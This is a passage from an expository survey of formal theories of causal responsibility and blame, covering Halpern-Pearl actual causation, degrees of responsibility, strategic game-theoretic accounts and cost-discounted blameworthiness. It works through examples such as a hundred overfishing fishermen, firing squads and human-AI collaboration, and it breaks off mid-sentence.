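The two approaches disagree about a simple vote. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and a machine counts 2 votes. One voter is decisive only if we suppose that the other did not vote in favour, which lowers the count to 1. The H-account rules out this supposition because the count lies on the path from the vote to the result, so neither vote is a cause. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two votes together are the cause. Halpern argues that the H-account is too strict, and that the supposition should be allowed as long as the measure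 still passes.

The lake example supports him. The variable $N$, the number of men who overfish, works like the voting machine. With $N$ in the model, no fisherman's catch is a cause on the H-account. If we delete $N$ and write $D$ directly in terms of the hundred choices, every man's catch becomes a cause, although the lake is the same. The modified definition gives the same answer in both models, but adding variables can change its answer in other cases. In the forest example, if we add variables for whether the lightning alone, the match alone or both started the fire, the lightning and the match each go from being part of a cause to being a cause. Halpern considers this reasonable, because someone who includes those variables evidently cares how the fire started.

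*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarises another rival definition, developed by Sander Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. On that basic idea, each fisherman's catch is a cause, because any set of ten overfishers suffices and needs all its members. The Halpern-Pearl definitions remain the most influential, according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), but researchers are still producing counterexamples and new proposals. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

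### Degrees of responsibility

Even if every fisherman is a cause, or part of one, we may want to say that each made little difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number for this, based on the 2001 definition. An event that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. Otherwise its degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables whose values we would have to change to make the event decisive.

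If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so $k = 5$ and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters is decisive and has degree 1, while the five on the losing side have degree 0. On the lake, ninety other men must hold back before one man's catch decides whether the fish live, so each fisherman's degree is 1/91.

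The sum of these numbers varies from group to group, so they are not shares of a whole. It is 6 for the six voters in the close election and about 1.1 for the hundred fishermen. Methods that divide a fixed total among a group's members, such as the Shapley value, serve a different purpose.

The degree of responsibility also depends on the model. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in the model with three variables, because her throw is decisive only if Billy doesn't throw. In the larger model it is 1, because her throw is decisive with $BH$ held at its actual value, which requires no change to what happened. Chockler and Halpern suggest that one might forbid the odd world in which Billy's accurate rock misses, which would return Suzy's degree to 1/2.

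Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, point out that the formula also considers only the smallest change that would make a player decisive, and ignores how many such changes there are. If players 1 and 3 could together have changed an outcome, and so could players 2 and 3, all three get 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs.

### Blame as expected responsibility

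So far the calculations have assumed that we know everything relevant. The agent usually did not. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility. An epistemic state gives a probability to each model $M$ and context $u$ that the agent considers possible before acting, and the degree of blame is

$$\sum_{(M,u)} \Pr(M,u) \times \mathrm{dr}(M,u),$$

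where $\mathrm{dr}(M,u)$ is the action's degree of responsibility in that situation, once the agent has acted.

In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet, and no marksman knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each considers all ten rifles equally likely to have it, each has degree of blame 1/10. In another example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, her rock and Billy's will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1 respectively, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8.

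A fisherman who was certain that everyone else would overfish has a degree of blame of 1/91. If he had instead given a 5% chance to exactly nine others overfishing and a 95% chance to all of them doing so, his degree of blame would be $0.05 + 0.95/91$, or about 0.06. Most of this comes from the 5% chance that his overfishing is decisive.

An agent's degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use to calculate it. A doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has degree of blame 0 given his actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have known, and given the beliefs he should have had, his degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, so a high degree of blame does not by itself establish moral fault.

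### Whether people judge this way

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested whether people's blame follows the $1/(k+1)$ rule. In one experiment, 61 psychology students in London read about teams of four players in a computer game that involved clicking on a moving dot. A team won if at least one of players A and B succeeded and players C and D both succeeded. This arrangement separates the rule from the simpler idea that people divide blame equally among everyone who failed. Equal division would give A the same blame whether B or C succeeded. The rule gives A less blame if B succeeded, which takes A further from being decisive, than if C succeeded, which brings A closer.

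The students rated each player's blame for a loss from 0 to 10. The ratings for A, who failed every time, were:

| Who succeeded | Changes needed to make A decisive | Degree of responsibility | Average blame for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B | 3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 6.95 |

The order of the ratings fits the rule, although the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 was not statistically significant. Equal division does not fit the ratings. But the ratings vary less than the rule predicts, and the students still gave A considerable blame when A was three changes from being decisive. When all four players failed, the students also blamed C and D more than A and B, even though each player was two changes from being decisive.

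The researchers' explanation resembles the objection by Baier and colleagues. There is only one way to make A decisive in two changes, which is for C and D to succeed. For D there are two, since C must succeed along with either A or B. Their revised formula replaces $k$ with

$$N = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} + \dots},$$

where each $n_i$ is the number of changes along one route. For D this gives $N = 1$ and a degree of 1/2, against 1/3 for A. A further experiment with 40 people and a different team supported the revision. Two players were each a single change from being decisive, but one of them had an additional, longer route, and that player received 19.25 points of blame out of 20 against 15.35 for the other.

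The revised formula works badly for larger groups. In the 11 to 0 vote, there are 252 ways to choose the five voters who must switch, so $N$ is 5/252 and each voter's degree is 0.98. That is almost the same as in the 6 to 5 vote, so the formula removes the difference that Chockler and Halpern set out to capture. For the fishermen, there are trillions of routes and the degree is almost 1. The experiments are good evidence that people pay attention to the number of routes, but they only involved teams of four.

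People may also treat success and failure differently. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found that people judge how critical a member is to a group by the credit that member could expect for a success, and disregard possible failures.

### When the other agents respond

Strategic agents often choose actions in response to each other's, which nobody did in the examples so far. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, and the victim survives. Did the antidote save the victim?

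If we remove the antidote and hold the assassin's action fixed, the victim dies, but if we let the assassin respond, the victim lives because the assassin no longer poisons the coffee. AC2 permits us to hold the assassin's action fixed and requires only one choice of $W$ that works, so all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition make the antidote a cause of survival. Halpern agrees that this is unreasonable. To avoid it, he ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and dismisses the world in which the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote in it, because that world contradicts the story.

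Interventions in a causal game need not hold the other agents' actions fixed. A post-policy intervention lets those actions respond, and a pre-policy intervention lets the other agents' policies change too. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of AI agents, takes the post-policy approach, overriding one agent's actions and using a learned causal model to predict how the others would respond. Policy changes matter when agents know how others will assign responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh their rewards, such as a shorter journey, against the responsibility they might bear for a collision. Other researchers make responsibility depend on whether an agent had a strategy that could have prevented the outcome.

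### Agents that act over time with partial information

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapt actual causation to agents that act over several steps. In these decision processes, each agent sees only part of the situation, and its information state contains whatever it uses to decide. The authors turn the process into a structural causal model by treating all randomness as exogenous variables.

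Two examples motivate their definition. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If he hadn't poisoned it the first time, he would have done so the second time, so saving the victim requires intervening on both choices. The but-for test therefore identifies the pair of choices as the cause of death, including the choice *not* to poison the water the second time. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives a better answer because it lets us hold the second choice fixed, which makes the first choice alone the cause.

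In the other example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into either the water or the wine. The assassin sees which one and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Normality doesn't help here because, the authors argue, it would also remove the assassin's action from the causes.

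Their definition starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome, and divides the set according to what each agent knew. An action is part of the cause if its agent would have been in the same information state in the imagined world where those actions are changed. Otherwise, it is only a background condition, or contingency. In the water example, the second choice is a contingency because the assassin would have found unpoisoned water. In the wine example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the minimal set leaves out the bodyguard's action.

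The authors also find a perverse incentive in the Chockler-Halpern degree as adapted to this setting. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1, but one who would have tried again has degree 1/2, because saving the victim takes two changes. In the new measure, an agent's own contingencies do not reduce its degree, so both assassins get 1. The measure can also average over all the causes in which an agent takes part.

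The authors tested the definitions on a card game called TeamGoofspiel. In each round, two teams of two bid cards for a prize card, and the team with the higher total wins its points. The authors analysed 250 games that one team failed to win. In games where that team made 12 choices, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition typically counted as causes at least two choices that were contingencies by the authors' own standard. The but-for test typically counted at least three. Correcting such errors changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility, and the largest change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. The choice of definition can therefore greatly change who appears responsible.

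### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can also affect an outcome mainly through how someone else responds to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician can override the system. Suppose the system recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but the patient would probably have lived if the system had recommended E. E may be the better treatment, or recommending E may have prompted the clinician to override the system.

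To separate these possibilities, the authors compare three imagined courses of events. The first shows how the clinician would act after the system recommends E. The second keeps the original recommendation, C, and shows what the system does afterward. In the third, the system recommends C and continues as it actually did, but the clinician acts as if it had recommended E. The effect that passes through the clinician is the change in the chance of survival from what actually happened to the third case.

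One test of the measure simulated up to 20 rounds of treatment and considered only alternative actions that, after a failure, would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. With the clinician's trust in the system set to 0.6 on a scale up to 1, close to 40% of the system's alternative actions had an effect through the clinician of more than 0.75. In those cases, a simple comparison of C with E would be a poor guide to the quality of the system's advice. At full trust the clinician never overrode the system, so the effect correctly fell to 0. An older measure, which follows particular paths through the causal diagram, still gave a positive effect at full trust.

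Determining this effect from observed data requires a further assumption about how randomness influences each variable. In a separate test where the true model was known, getting that assumption wrong could produce large errors, although the sepsis results changed little. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends the approach by splitting an action's total effect into a part that passes through other agents and a part that passes through the environment, then dividing the first part among those agents.

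### How hard the calculations are

Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. Given a set $W$ and an alternative value, anyone can quickly check whether AC2 holds, but no known method always finds such a set and value quickly. With 30 other variables, there are about a billion possible sets. For a cause made of several events, one must also prove that no smaller part would suffice, which makes the problem complete for a somewhat harder class, $D_1^P$. The older versions are harder still, $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for the 2001 version and $D_2^P$-complete for the 2005 one, because they add a condition that must hold for every subset of certain variables. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing a degree of responsibility under the 2001 version is about as hard, taking a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for $\Sigma_2^P$ problems.

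These are worst cases. The lake example is easy to compute despite its hundred men, because only the number who overfish matters. Where no such shortcut exists, one can search for causes within a fixed computing budget. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) tests this approach on three card games. Its method almost always came closer to the exact degrees of responsibility than random or brute-force search. But when the record of a game left too much doubt about the context, even unlimited computing could fail to give a good approximation.

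## Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

Whereas accounts of actual cause start from what happened, a second tradition starts from what the agents could have done. It holds an agent or group responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and they had a strategy that would have prevented it. The idea comes from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if that person could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the principle of alternate possibilities in 1969. Naumov and Tao (2021), in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, note that Frankfurt and many others think the principle has exceptions. The principle also states only a necessary condition for responsibility, whereas the formal definitions generally treat the power to prevent the outcome as sufficient too.

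### Looking forward and looking back

Baier, Funke and Majumdar give the most systematic set of definitions, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. They use game trees in which each complete play ends with a label instead of payoffs. The label records whether an event $E$ occurred, such as the death of the fish. States that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must choose the same way in all of them. A group acts as a single player that pools what its members know and remember. A player called Nature makes the chance moves.

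- **Forward responsibility** concerns the whole game. A group has it if some joint strategy of its members avoids $E$ whatever everyone else does.
- **Strategic backward responsibility** concerns one play that ended in $E$. A group has it if, at some point in that play, it had a strategy that would have avoided $E$ from every state it could not then rule out, whatever everyone else did.
- **Causal backward responsibility** concerns one such play and the strategies that everyone was following. A group has it if another strategy of its own would have avoided $E$ while the others kept to theirs and Nature's moves stayed the same.

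In all three cases the group must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes the same test. Otherwise anyone could become responsible by being added to a group that already passes it.

Backward causal and strategic responsibility can differ when two people each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Suppose one chooses heads and the other tails. Either could have prevented the mismatch by choosing the other side, so each individually has causal responsibility for it. But neither knew which side would match, so only the pair has strategic responsibility.

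A larger game shows how the notions depend on the course of play. Player 1 chooses mode A or mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side. $E$ again means that the two sides differ.

Nobody has forward responsibility alone. Players 1 and 3 have it together, because player 1 can choose mode B and player 3 can then copy Nature's coin. Players 2 and 3 also have it, because they can agree on heads in mode A, and player 3 can copy the coin in mode B. Two plays that end in a mismatch give these results:

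| What happened | Strategic responsibility | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Mode A: player 2 chose heads and player 3 tails. In mode B, player 3 would have copied the coin. | Players 1 and 3 together; players 2 and 3 together | Each of the three players alone |
| Mode B: Nature's coin showed heads and player 3 chose tails. In mode A, players 2 and 3 would both have chosen heads. | Player 3 alone | Player 1 alone; player 3 alone |

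In the second play, player 3 saw the coin and could have matched it. Player 1 could have prevented the mismatch by choosing mode A, but only because the other two players happened to have matching plans, which player 1 could not have known.

Baier and colleagues prove a theorem that connects responsibility in general with responsibility for particular events. It assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they have seen and done. Under this assumption, a group has forward responsibility exactly when, for every play that ends in $E$, it contains a strategically responsible group, and no smaller group meets this condition. In the example, players 1 and 3 meet it because they are strategically responsible together after a mismatch in mode A, and player 3 is responsible alone after a mismatch in mode B.

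The harder half of the proof combines many strategies into one. For each bad play, it uses the first information set at which the group could still have guaranteed safety. Perfect recall ensures that no play passes through two of these sets, so the group can combine the safe strategies that start from them without conflict. This works only if group members pool their information. Otherwise, one member may have to choose without knowing which of these strategies another member has started.

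### Strategies that a player can actually follow

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) explains the role of knowledge with a story about a poisoned king. Four leaders visit him with pills. North's contains 1 gram of poison, East's 3 grams, West's 3 grams of an antidote and South's 5 grams of the antidote. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 leftover grams of either are enough to kill. North and East have access to the king's wine first, then West and South, and none of them knows what the others do. All four drop their pills into the wine, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies.

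North and West could apparently have saved the king by keeping their pills. East's 3 grams of poison would not have been lethal, and South's pill would have turned them into 2 grams of antidote. But if East had kept his pill as well, South's 5 grams would have killed the king. North has to choose at the same time as East, and West can't see what East did, so they can't tell whether keeping their pills is safe.

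The definition therefore allows only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that look the same to the player. If $q \sim_a q'$ means that agent $a$ cannot tell state $q$ from state $q'$, a strategy $\zeta_a$ is uniform when

$$q \sim_a q' \quad \text{implies} \quad \zeta_a(q) = \zeta_a(q').$$

West and South had a uniform strategy that would have worked, in which West drops his pill and South keeps his. The wine would then have contained at most 1 gram of poison or 3 grams of antidote, whatever North and East did. The responsible groups are South with any one of the other three, and North, East and West together.

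A player can have a uniform strategy that works without knowing that it will work. Suppose we draw the two-coin game as a tree in which player 1 moves first and player 2 cannot see the move. Once player 1 has chosen heads, "choose heads" is a uniform strategy for player 2 that succeeds from the actual state. Under the 2019 definition, player 2 is therefore responsible for a mismatch and player 1 is not, although neither knew the other's choice. Baier and colleagues raise this objection, so they require a strategy to succeed from every state in the information set. Under their definition, responsibility doesn't depend on the order in which the tree lists simultaneous moves.

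They treat the case of ten marksmen, one of whom unknowingly has the only live bullet, in the same way. The man with the live bullet is causally responsible by himself, but only all ten together are strategically responsible. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) compares responsibility without such knowledge to strict liability, under which the law punishes a guilty act without a guilty mind. It also presents a logic of knowledge and blame that is sound and complete, meaning that its axioms yield exactly the valid principles that the language can express.

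### Preventing an outcome and seeing to it

An agent can also be responsible for making an outcome certain. Naumov and Tao compare this form of responsibility, "seeing to it", with being blamable. An agent is blamable for an outcome that occurred if some available action would have prevented it for certain and the agent knew this beforehand. An agent sees to an outcome if the chosen action guarantees it, the agent knows this when acting, and the agent did not know beforehand that the outcome was unavoidable. Because of the last condition, nobody is responsible for the truth of $2 + 2 = 4$.

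Executions by shooting show how the two come apart:

| Who shoots | Is each shooter blamable? | Does each shooter see to the death? |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Yes | Yes |
| A squad with live rounds | No | Yes |
| A squad in which at least one rifle, nobody knows which, has a blank | No | No |

In a firing squad with live rounds, no shooter can save the prisoner by not firing, but any shooter who fires makes the death certain. If one of eight rifles is loaded with a blank, each shooter has a 7/8 chance of having a live round, but none knows that firing will kill. Neither test applies in this case, because both require certainty. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of limitation with a logic that combines probability with strategic power, time and knowledge.

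Naumov and Tao prove that blame can be expressed in terms of seeing to it. If $B_a\varphi$ means that agent $a$ is blamable for $\varphi$, and $ST_a\varphi$ that $a$ sees to $\varphi$, then

$$B_a\varphi \quad \text{is equivalent to} \quad \varphi \wedge ST_a \neg ST_a \neg\varphi.$$

In words, $\varphi$ happened, and the agent saw to it that she did not prevent it. Another action would have guaranteed that $\varphi$ did not happen, but her action ruled out that guarantee.

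Conversely, statements about seeing to it cannot be translated into statements about blame, even with an operator for what the agent knows beforehand. The proof uses two games with a single player, Alice, who has three actions. Action $a$ always produces $\varphi$, and action $c$ may or may not. Action $b$ behaves like $a$ in one game and like $c$ in the other. If Alice chooses $b$ and $\varphi$ happens, she saw to it only in the game where $b$ guaranteed it. But none of her actions could have ruled out $\varphi$ in either game, so statements about blame and prior knowledge have the same truth values in both.

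When agents take turns, the order of their moves can determine who could have prevented an outcome. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, illustrates this with a clemency procedure from Montana. A board either denies a prisoner's petition or recommends it to the governor, who then grants or refuses it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, only the governor could have freed the prisoner. If the governor decided first and the board second, their positions would be reversed. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, point out that a table of the two parties' strategies would be the same for either order, so a definition based only on the table cannot distinguish the two orders.

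Seeing to it is harder to define in such games. Shi requires that the agent could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last alternative. By this definition, a board that denies the petition sees to it that the prisoner stays in prison. If an overall plan that guaranteed the outcome were enough, the governor would be responsible for planning to refuse a petition that never reached him. If removing the last alternative were enough, a doctor who neglected a patient for six days and provided a certain cure on the seventh would get credit for seeing to the recovery, even though the patient could have died before then.

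### When nobody counts as responsible

Suppose we add a clerk who decides whether the petition goes to the board first or straight to the governor. The clerk sends it to the board, which denies it. Nobody is responsible in either sense for the prisoner's continued imprisonment. None of the three could have ensured his release, because the clerk and the board each needed the governor's agreement, and the governor needed the petition to reach him. The board also could not have guaranteed his continued imprisonment from the start, because the clerk might have bypassed it.

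Shi addresses the gap with higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for facts about responsibility. The clerk could have sent the petition straight to the governor, who would then have either freed the prisoner or been responsible for not doing so. The clerk could therefore have prevented the gap, and so could the board by recommending clemency. Shi proves that no gap remains at high enough orders when every player sees all earlier moves. Shi and Naumov find that gaps may remain at every order when players lack this information.

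*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, with perfect information, a decision procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", which roughly means that some agent always ends up able to decide the outcome alone.

### The fishermen

Any 91 fishermen could have saved the fish by holding back, whatever the other nine did, and no smaller group could have guaranteed it. The groups with forward responsibility are therefore those of exactly 91 men. The same groups have strategic backward responsibility, because the men chose without seeing one another and so no group learned anything during the year that would have made its task easier.

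They also have causal responsibility, but only because all hundred men overfished. If exactly ten had overfished, each of the ten would have been causally responsible on his own, while strategic responsibility would still have required 91 men. Knowledge could also have reduced the number required for strategic responsibility. If the last fisherman had counted nine overfishers before him and then overfished, he would have been strategically responsible on his own.

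No single fisherman saw to the death of the fish, because one overfisher does not guarantee it, though any ten do. Like each member of the firing squad with a blank, each fisherman alone can neither prevent the outcome nor guarantee it.

### Power to prevent and actual causation

The groups of 91 are also the causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Baier and colleagues explain such matches by turning a causal model into a game. Their construction resembles that of Kerkhove and colleagues, but it treats every variable as a player, even those that no agent controls. In a given context, each player's strategy is its variable's equation, so changing some players' strategies has the same effect as intervening on their variables. A set of variables therefore has causal backward responsibility exactly when its values are a but-for cause, possibly a joint one, as with the 91 men.

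Kerkhove and colleagues extend the match to causes that pass the Halpern-Pearl test only when other variables are held fixed, but only by first building those fixed values into the game. An investigator therefore cannot use the game to discover what to hold fixed.

When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, the Halpern-Pearl definition singles out Suzy's throw by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Baier and colleagues object that this fact is not anyone's decision, and that responsibility should depend only on what agents could choose. They hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible, and compare them to two assassins who shoot the same person at once. Few people would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second. The comparison is persuasive about moral responsibility, but an investigator couldn't use it to determine whose bullet killed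 the victim.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a similar case in which one enemy poisons a traveller's water, another empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Only the second enemy is responsible on a causal account, but on theirs the two are jointly responsible, since neither could have saved the traveller alone.

The strategic tradition handles the case of an assassin who poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put an antidote in it better than the Halpern-Pearl definition does. Its test for causal responsibility holds the assassin's strategy fixed instead of his action, so it assigns the bodyguard no responsibility for the victim's survival.

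Baier and colleagues also claim a computational advantage, because checking whether a group is responsible takes only polynomial time in the size of the game. But a game tree can be exponentially larger than the causal model it represents, so the advantage is smaller than it appears.

### Combining the two tests

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) defines a test of responsibility for agents who move simultaneously. The test requires both a causal contribution to the outcome and the power to prevent it. The paper uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world, and treats all agents' moves at one time step as a single joint action.

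One method for finding causes starts with the joint action that made the outcome true and replaces individual moves in it with "wait" until only a smallest sufficient set remains. It then traces back to the earlier moves that made this set possible or effective. This produces one or more causal chains. A group is causally responsible if all its members contributed a move to the same chain. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else kept to their strategies. A group has combined responsibility if it meets both conditions.

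In one example, two killers each add half of a lethal dose to a drink, and a waiter serves it. If the waiter had not served it, the second killer would have done so a moment later. A guard could have intervened but did nothing.

| Group | Causal responsibility | Passive responsibility | Combined responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
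| The guard | No | Yes | No |

The examples of the waiter and the guard show that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. Each killer meets the definition of passive responsibility on his own, because he could have prevented the attempt by withholding his half of the dose. The definition does not require a group to be minimal.

Under the combined test, only the killers are responsible here, but the test can leave nobody responsible when an outcome has more causes than necessary. In Karimian and colleagues' version of the bottle story, Suzy's second throw and Billy's only throw break the bottle together, though either person's moves would have been enough. Each is causally responsible through a separate chain, but they could have saved the bottle only by acting together. Because they do not belong to the same chain, no group passes both tests.

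The lake example has the same result. Ten overfishers are enough to kill the fish, so a causal chain contains the moves of only ten fishermen, but at least 91 would have been needed to prevent the deaths. No group of fishermen therefore passes both the causal test and the strategic test.

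## Blameworthiness: what the agent believed and what avoidance would have cost

The causal and strategic tests leave out how likely an agent thought the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. Both usually matter when people assign blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner combine these two factors into a degree of blameworthiness from 0 to 1. They treat blameworthiness as one of three parts of moral responsibility, along with actual causation and intention, and leave open how to combine the three.

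### How much difference the agent expected to make

Like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the calculation starts from the agent's epistemic state, which here also includes a utility for every way the world could turn out. The total probability of the models and contexts in which an action $a$ would lead to an outcome $\varphi$ is $\Pr([A \leftarrow a]\varphi)$. The difference that $a$ makes, compared with an alternative $a'$, is

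$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\; \Pr([A \leftarrow a]\varphi) - \Pr([A \leftarrow a']\varphi)\big).$$

In the earlier example, Suzy considered four situations equally likely. Her throw determines whether the bottle breaks only in the one where Billy doesn't throw, so $\delta$ is 1/4. Her degree of blame was 5/8, because that measure also counts situations in which Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

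A degree of blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would not help the first five, but would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. If pulling the lever costs nothing, a bystander who doesn't pull it has degree 0 for the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare choosing the outcome to a prosecutor deciding which charges to bring.

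Good results elsewhere therefore do not reduce the blame. A person who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might call this person responsible but not blameworthy.

The degree of blameworthiness doesn't depend on the actual outcome. An assassin who shoots and misses gets the same score as one who hits, if they had the same beliefs and alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the actual result when they decide on punishment. The degree of blameworthiness is closer to the judgment of wrongness.

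### The cost of the alternative

Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. He did nothing, and Tom died. Here $\delta$ is 1, but few people would blame Bob.

To allow for this, the modeller picks out the variables that describe the burden of an action, such as danger, effort, time or emotional strain. The expected cost $c(a)$ is the utility that the agent would expect to lose through the effect of $a$ on those variables alone. The modeller also chooses a number $N$, larger than the cost of any available action. The degree of blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

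$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

If the alternative costs no more than what the agent did, the fraction is 1 and there is no discount. A very large $N$ makes cost almost irrelevant, while an $N$ just above the highest cost nearly excuses an agent whose only alternative was the most expensive one. The overall degree is the maximum over all alternatives:

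$$db_N(a,\varphi) = \max_{a'} db_N(a,a',\varphi).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doing nothing costs Bob 0 and giving up his life costs him 100. He could also have phoned for help, which would have cost him 5 and cut Tom's probability of death from 1 to 0.6.

| Bob's alternative | $\delta$ | Extra cost | Blame if $N = 110$ | Blame if $N = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone for help | 0.4 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
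| Give up his life | 1 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

With $N = 110$, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 0.38, based on his failure to telephone. Because the degree is the maximum over his alternatives, he can't excuse himself by pointing to the one that would have killed him. With $N = 1{,}000$, his degree is 0.90, based on his failure to die for Tom. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount somewhat subjective and expect $N$ to vary with the situation, but they give no method for choosing it. Two people who agree on every fact about Bob can therefore reach very different scores.

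### The fast robot

Hammond and colleagues adapt the formula to causal games and apply it to the two warehouse robots. They use the equilibrium in which robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols only if it sees robot one moving quickly. Moving quickly breaks something with probability 1/3, and moving slowly never does, so $\delta$ is 1/3. In this version, cost covers the agent's whole payoff. Robot one's expected payoff is 2 at either speed, so slowing down has no extra cost, and its degree of blameworthiness for a breakage is 1/3.

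This calculation treats slowing down as a post-policy intervention. If we treat it as a pre-policy intervention instead, so that robot two can choose a new policy, the blame in this equilibrium is still 1/3. But in the equilibrium where robot two patrols whatever it sees, the two questions have different answers. With $N = 2$, the payoffs give:

| Outcome | Robot one's blame if robot two keeps its policy | Robot one's blame if robot two can choose a new one |
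|---|---|---|
| Something breaks | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The order fails | 0 | 1/2 |

If robot two keeps its policy, it still patrols behind a slow robot and obstructs it half the time. Slowing down would therefore halve robot one's payoff, which reduces its blame, and the order would be just as likely to fail. If robot two knows in advance that robot one will be slow, it stays put and the order succeeds. Holding the policy fixed seems fairer if robot one had no way to announce its speed, because it could not have changed robot two's policy.

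### Whose beliefs count

Like the degree of blame, the formula can use either the agent's actual beliefs or the beliefs the agent should have had. Two cases show why the choice matters. A man who sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely drinks several bottles of beer, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. A doctor who was too lazy to read the literature warning of the danger prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition.

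Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use either man's own probabilities. If the added risk of death stated in the warning were 30%, for example, the doctor's degree of blameworthiness would rise from 0 to 0.3, before any discount for cost.

The same issue arises for utilities. If we use the agent's own utilities, a man who cares more about his shoes than about a stranger's life could be much less blameworthy for not wading into a pond to save the stranger. We could use a reasonable person's utilities instead, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree about which utilities and beliefs are reasonable. Using reasonable beliefs can also excuse too much. Someone who tries to kill with a method that he wrongly thinks is deadly would then have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.

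Hammond and colleagues use the game's own probabilities, and suggest that this may suit an arbiter or a system's designer, who judges from outside.

For AI systems, a standard of reasonable belief has to come from somebody. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a system that decides a case itself when it is confident and flags it for a human when it is not. They first measure how much more often this arrangement errs than a human working alone, and discount the result for the savings. They then assign responsibility for each particular error:

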